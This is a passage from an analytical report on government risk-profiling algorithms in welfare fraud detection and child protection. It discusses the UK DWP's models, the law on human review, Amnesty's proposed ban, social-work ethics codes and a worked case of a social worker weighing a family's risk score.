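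An older model also fits the department's wording. Since 2021, DWP has used machine learning to score requests for advances, which are loans to support people until their first Universal Credit payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record, describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment. Staff review requests that score above a threshold, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, so here too a person checks the case before any investigation.

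That person does not necessarily remove the model's bias. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes internal documents that show consistent, statistically significant bias in the advances model, which scores almost a million requests a year. Analyses of this model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. These may partly reflect real differences in error or fraud, and DWP reported in 2024 that it had no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible nationality discrimination, sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

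### Whether human review changes the rules

DWP needs a lawful basis, a justification for using health data, and an impact assessment even if, as it says, staff make the final decisions. In the EU, human oversight is one of the duties attached to a high-risk system, and meeting it does not remove the others. Only the special rules on solely automated decisions depend on how much a person contributes.

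A Universal Credit review involves at least two decisions. Staff first choose a claim, with or without the model's help, and later examine the documents and decide whether to change the payment. The payment decision is a human one if somebody actually reads the bank statements. Whether the choice of claim is also a human decision depends on staff being able to see why the model suggested it, having time to look at it and being free to leave it alone. Under guidelines that European data-protection regulators adopted in 2017, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a "token gesture" is not enough. Allegheny County's screeners had both authority and competence, yet they followed more than half of the mistaken flags that a software fault had produced.

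Reviews of Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, show how little influence staff can have over an automated selection. According to Big Brother Watch, the Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to score more than two million recipients a year and refers the 400,000 with the highest scores to councils for review. Councils can usually skip someone only if they have reviewed that person recently. If this is right, the decision about whom to review is in effect automated, even though council staff carry out the reviews.

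Only 34% of these reviews led to a change in payment, although a pilot had found overpayments in 68% of high-risk claims. Big Brother Watch counts almost 380,000 people over three years whose payments were correct but whom the system flagged. If these people account for the 66% of reviews that led to no change, councils completed about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, about 184,000 of those would have been needless, nearly 200,000 fewer than Big Brother Watch's count.

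For Article 22 to apply, the selection would also need to have a significant effect. A letter asking for documents can have serious consequences, because people usually have only a month to reply and thousands have had their benefit suspended or stopped for not responding in time. The SyRI judgment also helps claimants here, since the court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no direct legal consequences. In December 2026 a disabled woman told Disability News Service that repeated reviews had ruined her life, even though DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts (*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman*, 2026). Her account can't show how common such harm is, or that a model selected her, but it suggests that not every review is a trivial administrative step.

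The argument that the Housing Benefit system falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions is therefore weak. The argument could be stronger for the Universal Credit test if staff regularly reject the model's suggestions, so DWP should publish how often they do. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, calls for departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

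### Amnesty's proposed ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that better safeguards cannot make risk profiling acceptable. It calls on states to ban the practice in social security, policing and migration, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, so the ban would cover fraud scores but apparently not the models that rank people for housing or cash aid.

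Amnesty gives three reasons why human review is not enough. By the time a caseworker sees a flag, the system has already treated the person differently. Extra checks on a group will uncover more violations in that group, and these findings seem to confirm the suspicion and may enter the next set of training data. Nobody has solved the problem of staff trusting a computer's output too readily.

The report also argues that fraud models cannot work well, because their labels mix honest mistakes with cheating and past enforcement shapes their data. Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and says it also looked for more favourable findings. Its conclusion that the models are "fundamentally inaccurate" goes too far, because Rotterdam's evaluation found that the city's model did somewhat better than random selection. Amnesty's claim that governments have published remarkably little evidence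 that these systems are effective is better supported. Even Big Brother Watch's figure of 34% is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors random checks would find.

DWP defends regulated use by pointing to problems with the alternatives. In its fairness assessment of the advances model, it says it cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from everyone before paying an advance would be inefficient and add steps for honest claimants. Those steps could delay payment, and a delay of a few days is serious for someone with no money until the first payment.

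In its argument, the department leaves out random checks, which would spread the burden evenly but disturb more people for each error found. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and a model can pick a group in which 30% are. To find 3,000 wrong claims, staff would have to review 10,000 of the model's picks or 30,000 random claims. They would review 7,000 people with correct claims if they used the model, compared with 27,000 under random selection.

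Those 20,000 avoided reviews are a strong argument for the model, unless the 7,000 people are disproportionately disabled or foreign-born. Amnesty holds that a higher detection rate cannot justify treating such groups differently. A supporter of regulation would ask how large the difference is and whether a better model could reduce it. Banning models would not remove bias if caseworkers then chose the claims themselves, as Amsterdam's experience showed, so a ban would need to specify what would replace the models.

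A ban would also have to say when an agency may act on a mismatch between records found through data matching. Amnesty International's definition contrasts group probabilities with individual behaviour that "concretely indicates fraud". A payslip for wages that somebody never declared would seem to be concrete evidence, so an agency could presumably still act on it. Yet Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) includes Robodebt, which relied on data matching, among its examples.

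DWP could test its argument during the Universal Credit trial by also reviewing a random sample of claims. Comparing this sample with the claims the model selects would show how many more errors reviewers find with the model, and which claimants with correct claims it selects more often than random selection would. Amnesty would still object in principle, but Parliament could weigh that objection against a measured benefit.

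## What social-work ethics asks of practitioners who use profiles

A council may have a lawful basis for scoring a family, but its social worker can still owe the family more than the law requires. Professional codes set out these further duties, including the codes of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) in the United States and the British Association of Social Workers (BASW). The International Federation of Social Workers (IFSW) publishes principles that national associations are expected to follow. The duties are general, so social workers must decide how they apply to a risk score.

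### What the codes require

NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the American code, lists what people should know before they consent to a service: its purpose, its risks, the alternatives, how long their consent lasts, and their right to refuse or withdraw it. People who have no choice about receiving a service should still learn how far they can refuse it. Workers should also get clients' consent before searching for them electronically, except to prevent serious harm or for other "compelling professional reasons". This rule was probably written with search engines in mind, but opening a family's linked records is similar.

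Self-determination is a person's right to make their own choices. The NASW code lets social workers limit it when someone's actions pose a "serious, foreseeable, and imminent risk". A score for the chance that a child will be removed within two years does not by itself show such a risk. The British code (BASW, 2024) adds that social workers need to acknowledge their own coercive power and that of their organisations. IASSW's *Global Social Work Statement of Ethical Principles* (2024), a longer version of the international principles, states that social workers' control functions in fields such as child protection often limit self-determination.

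Under IFSW's *Global Social Work Statement of Ethical Principles* (2018), confidentiality can give way to a risk of harm or to legal restrictions, but workers should tell people about these limits. When workers disclose confidential information, NASW asks them to reveal as little as possible and, where feasible, to tell the client first.

BASW tells social workers to record only relevant matters, give the source of their information and separate fact from opinion. Rotterdam's fields for a welfare recipient's appearance and attitude would probably not have met that standard. Under the codes, social workers should also understand the technology they use and challenge unjust policies, in public if necessary.

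### Duties without the power to carry them out

Some of these duties go beyond the law. The GDPR's right to an explanation of a decision's logic depends on its rules for automated decisions, but BASW members should be ready to justify any judgement, automated or not, in terms the person can understand. NASW members should withhold a client's records only in exceptional circumstances, when there is compelling evidence that access would cause serious harm.

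Workers may be unable to meet their ethical obligations even when they want to. Allegheny County's investigators, for example, never see the score, so they can't explain it to a parent. A clinic social worker who told a Medicaid patient in 2024 that immigration officers would not get her address was repeating the government's own promise. When a court orders disclosure that could harm a client, NASW advises asking the court to withdraw or narrow the order. That advice could not help the clinic worker, because the federal agency already held the address.

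The codes also cover only some of the people involved. BASW's code binds its members, but the analyst who chose the label or the vendor who set the threshold may not belong to any such body. NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities in Practice Settings* says workers should not let an employer's policies interfere with ethical practice, which is a lot to ask of a caseworker who could lose her job. IFSW says that social workers must not be penalised for speaking out and need not act when it would put them at risk, but it does not employ them and cannot guarantee their jobs.

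### Guidance on AI

The newer guidance mostly concerns software that generates text. BASW's *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) covers tools such as note-takers. It advises checking output more closely when it matters more, so recommendations drafted from an assessment need more scrutiny than the transcript of a routine meeting. It also says that employers should provide training and that social workers should not have to use a tool without it. Accountability for using the output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker". This is reasonable for a case note, which a social worker can compare with her memory of the visit, but much less so for a risk score if she can't see how the model produced it.

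In the United States, the Moritz Center (2026) at the University of Texas surveyed 1,179 social workers with NASW between October 2025 and February 2026. Two-thirds said the profession's most pressing need was clear guidelines on the ethical use of AI, according to NASW's *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence*. The release adds that workers may not always know where AI is present or what choice they have about it, which would make it hard to explain to clients. A group revising NASW's code has recommended supplementary guidance on AI. Delegates were due to vote on the revised code on 18 November 2026, according to NASW's *Current and Future Actions*. Research described in the University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) found that professional bodies had been slow to respond.

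IFSW's ethics commission lists data-driven decision-making among the ethical risks it is following, and names confidentiality as one of the issues (IFSW, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Indigenous Peoples’ self-determination* (2026), IFSW's Indigenous Commission goes further, warning that people in small populations are easier to re-identify. It also wants Indigenous peoples to be able to give or withhold consent for the use of their data, and one client's signature would not be enough for that.

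Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that two research projects the regulator commissioned in 2025 both found generative AI to be the most used type. The regulator's professional standards apply in every role and setting, so they cover a worker reading a risk score. But Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* notes that the field has no statutory guidance on AI, which leaves much of the detail to employers.

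### A worked case: one mother's score

Suppose a school in England reports that Leo, aged six, has missed twelve days this term. Ellen, a council social worker, opens the file and finds that a model has scored the family 84 out of 100, above its threshold of 80. The screen lists three reasons: the absences, rent arrears and "parental mental ill health". The third comes from a record that Leo's mother, Marta, was treated for depression eleven years ago.

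Ellen first checks for anything urgent. If the school had mentioned bruises, she would see Leo that day whatever the score. It hasn't, so she asks the data team what the score means. The team says the model predicts whether a child will be put on a child protection plan within a year, and that this happens to 30 of every 100 children it flags. The council itself decides which children go on a plan, so even a correct prediction does not prove harm.

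Ellen also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose 5% of the children the model scores go on a plan, which is odds of 1 to 19. If Leo's three risk factors together multiply the odds by 8, his odds are 8 to 19, or about 30%. His absences might account for a factor of 3 within that 8. If Ellen sees the score and then worries more because Leo keeps missing school, she in effect multiplies by 3 again and raises the odds to 24 to 19, or 56%, although she has learned nothing new.

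Ellen asks the data team to run the model without the depression record, and the score falls to 66, which is too low for a flag. She now knows to check the record of that old treatment first, though the lower score does not show that Leo is safe.

Software matched that record to Marta, so Ellen checks that it isn't about another woman with a similar name. She also checks who made the entry and whether it records a diagnosis or somebody's impression. She does not search Marta's social media. She would like to speak to Marta's doctor, but nothing so far justifies doing so without asking Marta first.

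When they meet, Ellen explains that the school's report prompted the visit, that a computer model also flagged the family, and that the old treatment counted towards the flag. She says who she would like to contact and what she would have to pass on without permission, such as signs that someone was hurting Leo. If refusing to talk could lead to a formal investigation, she says that too, because calling the visit voluntary would mislead Marta. If there had been a risk that someone would threaten Leo into silence, Ellen could have delayed some of this explanation and recorded why.

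Marta says her treatment ended after a year and that Leo has asthma. The school finds letters from a clinic covering nine of the twelve absences. Ellen could now write "high-risk mother, history of mental illness", but that would be damaging, and it could also raise Marta's next score if the council's software searches case notes. It would be fairer to give the score and its date, and to explain that one input was a record of depression treatment that Marta says ended ten years ago. Ellen would also cite the clinic's letters as the source of the explanation for the absences and put her own opinion in a separate paragraph.

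How Marta can correct the profile depends on what is wrong. If the record belongs to another woman, the council should break the link, run the model again and tell everyone who received the alert. If the health service made a false entry, Marta has to ask it to change the entry, and Ellen can help her write the request. If the entry is true but old, there may be nothing to correct, but Marta can ask the council to add that she recovered and can object to its using the record at all.

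Ellen can set the score aside once she has checked the facts behind it, because it then adds little to what she knows. She still asks about the three unexplained absences and the rent. If the file had shown her new information, such as earlier reports from another address, she should have followed it up even if she distrusted the score. Less experienced workers may find this harder, and a speaker quoted in BASW's *Social work policy panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) warned that they may use AI as a crutch.

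Refusing to use the tool at all is a bigger step. Ellen would have good grounds if nobody could tell her what the model predicts or how often its flags are wrong, or if managers forbade her to disagree with it. She could raise this with her supervisor, then with the council's principal social worker. BASW members can also get support from its advice service. The code also expects her to be prepared to blow the whistle. But if she refuses alone, Marta's score stays in the system and a colleague may get the case. A joint refusal would be harder to ignore, and NASW explicitly allows its members to take organised action, including through unions, to improve services to clients.

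### When protecting someone means sharing without consent

Getting consent can seem optional when a child may be in danger. A parent who is hurting a child should not be able to block a phone call between a doctor and a social worker.

NASW's code recognises that a legal duty to report child abuse may override loyalty to a client. This matters for neglect, which can build up over months and so might not meet the code's test of imminent harm. BASW makes an exception to consent where the law requires action to protect someone from a risk of serious harm. Under both exceptions, practitioners must still share only what is relevant and be open with the family where that is safe.

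Supporters of data linkage could answer that the signs of neglect are often spread across different services. A dentist sees a child's untreated teeth and a housing officer sees a flat without heating, but neither thinks the matter serious enough to break a confidence. Only someone who knew about both would worry. This is a reason to join records before anyone reports a concern, but only if the system finds such children, and the models in the English trials missed most of them.

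Until profiling systems perform better, it is easier to defend gathering information only after somebody raises a concern about a particular child. The worker can then ask the agencies likely to know something, tell the parents unless this would endanger the child, and record the reasons.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

In services that offer help, people should be able to refuse profiling without losing the service. If clients do not want a service delivered through technology, NASW expects workers to help them find another way to get it. Newcastle's note-taker and Orange County's homelessness database both come with a promise that people can refuse them and still get help. An agency could test its promise by checking whether people who refuse wait longer for help than similar people who agree.

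Layered consent means giving people a short explanation first, with more detail for those who want it and a separate choice for each use of their data. A shelter resident could let staff see his health needs tonight, refuse to share them with other agencies, and decide about research next week. Chicago's form partly does this by offering three levels of sharing. The interviews in Togo support explaining the data before asking for a decision, but they do not show that layered forms lead to better decisions. However the form is designed, a resident cannot safely refuse if his bed depends on agreeing.

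Agencies disagree about whether to show families their scores. In 2022, Larimer County, Colorado, told the Associated Press that it planned to share scores with families if it adopted its screening tool, and a manager there said it would be unethical not to. Oregon did not share scores from its statewide tool, which it dropped that summer. The Larimer trial measured the effects of showing scores to staff, so it is not evidence about showing them to parents.

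Disclosure lets a parent point out that an arrest was another woman's or that a treatment ended years ago, which staff may have no way of noticing. But a score on its own could terrify her, or give an abusive ex-partner something to use in a custody dispute. NASW sensibly says that workers who fear a client will misunderstand a record should help her interpret it. To keep the score from an ex-partner, workers also need to be careful about who else sees it. A list of the records behind the score would probably help a parent more than the number, because she can check the list.

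BASW's *AI, social work and our shared future* calls for co-design with people who use services. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients won changes to the city's fraud model this way but could not stop the project. If participants can only suggest improvements, co-design does little to protect them from a system that should not exist.

An agency should therefore decide before launch what results would make it stop using a profile. The researchers in the English trials similarly set a pass mark in advance, which made it hard to explain away the result when every model failed. A rule for a live system might set a minimum share of flags that must be correct and a maximum gap in that share between groups. The agency also needs to check enough flags to distinguish a real gap from chance. If 30% of flags are correct in each of two groups, and the agency has checked 100 flags per group, chance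 alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 flags per group, the figure is about 4 points.

A small agency may never collect that many, so its rule should also cover inconclusive evidence. If the model can start an investigation, switching it off is the safer default. Someone outside the project should have the power to do this, because the managers who bought the system have reasons to keep waiting for better results.
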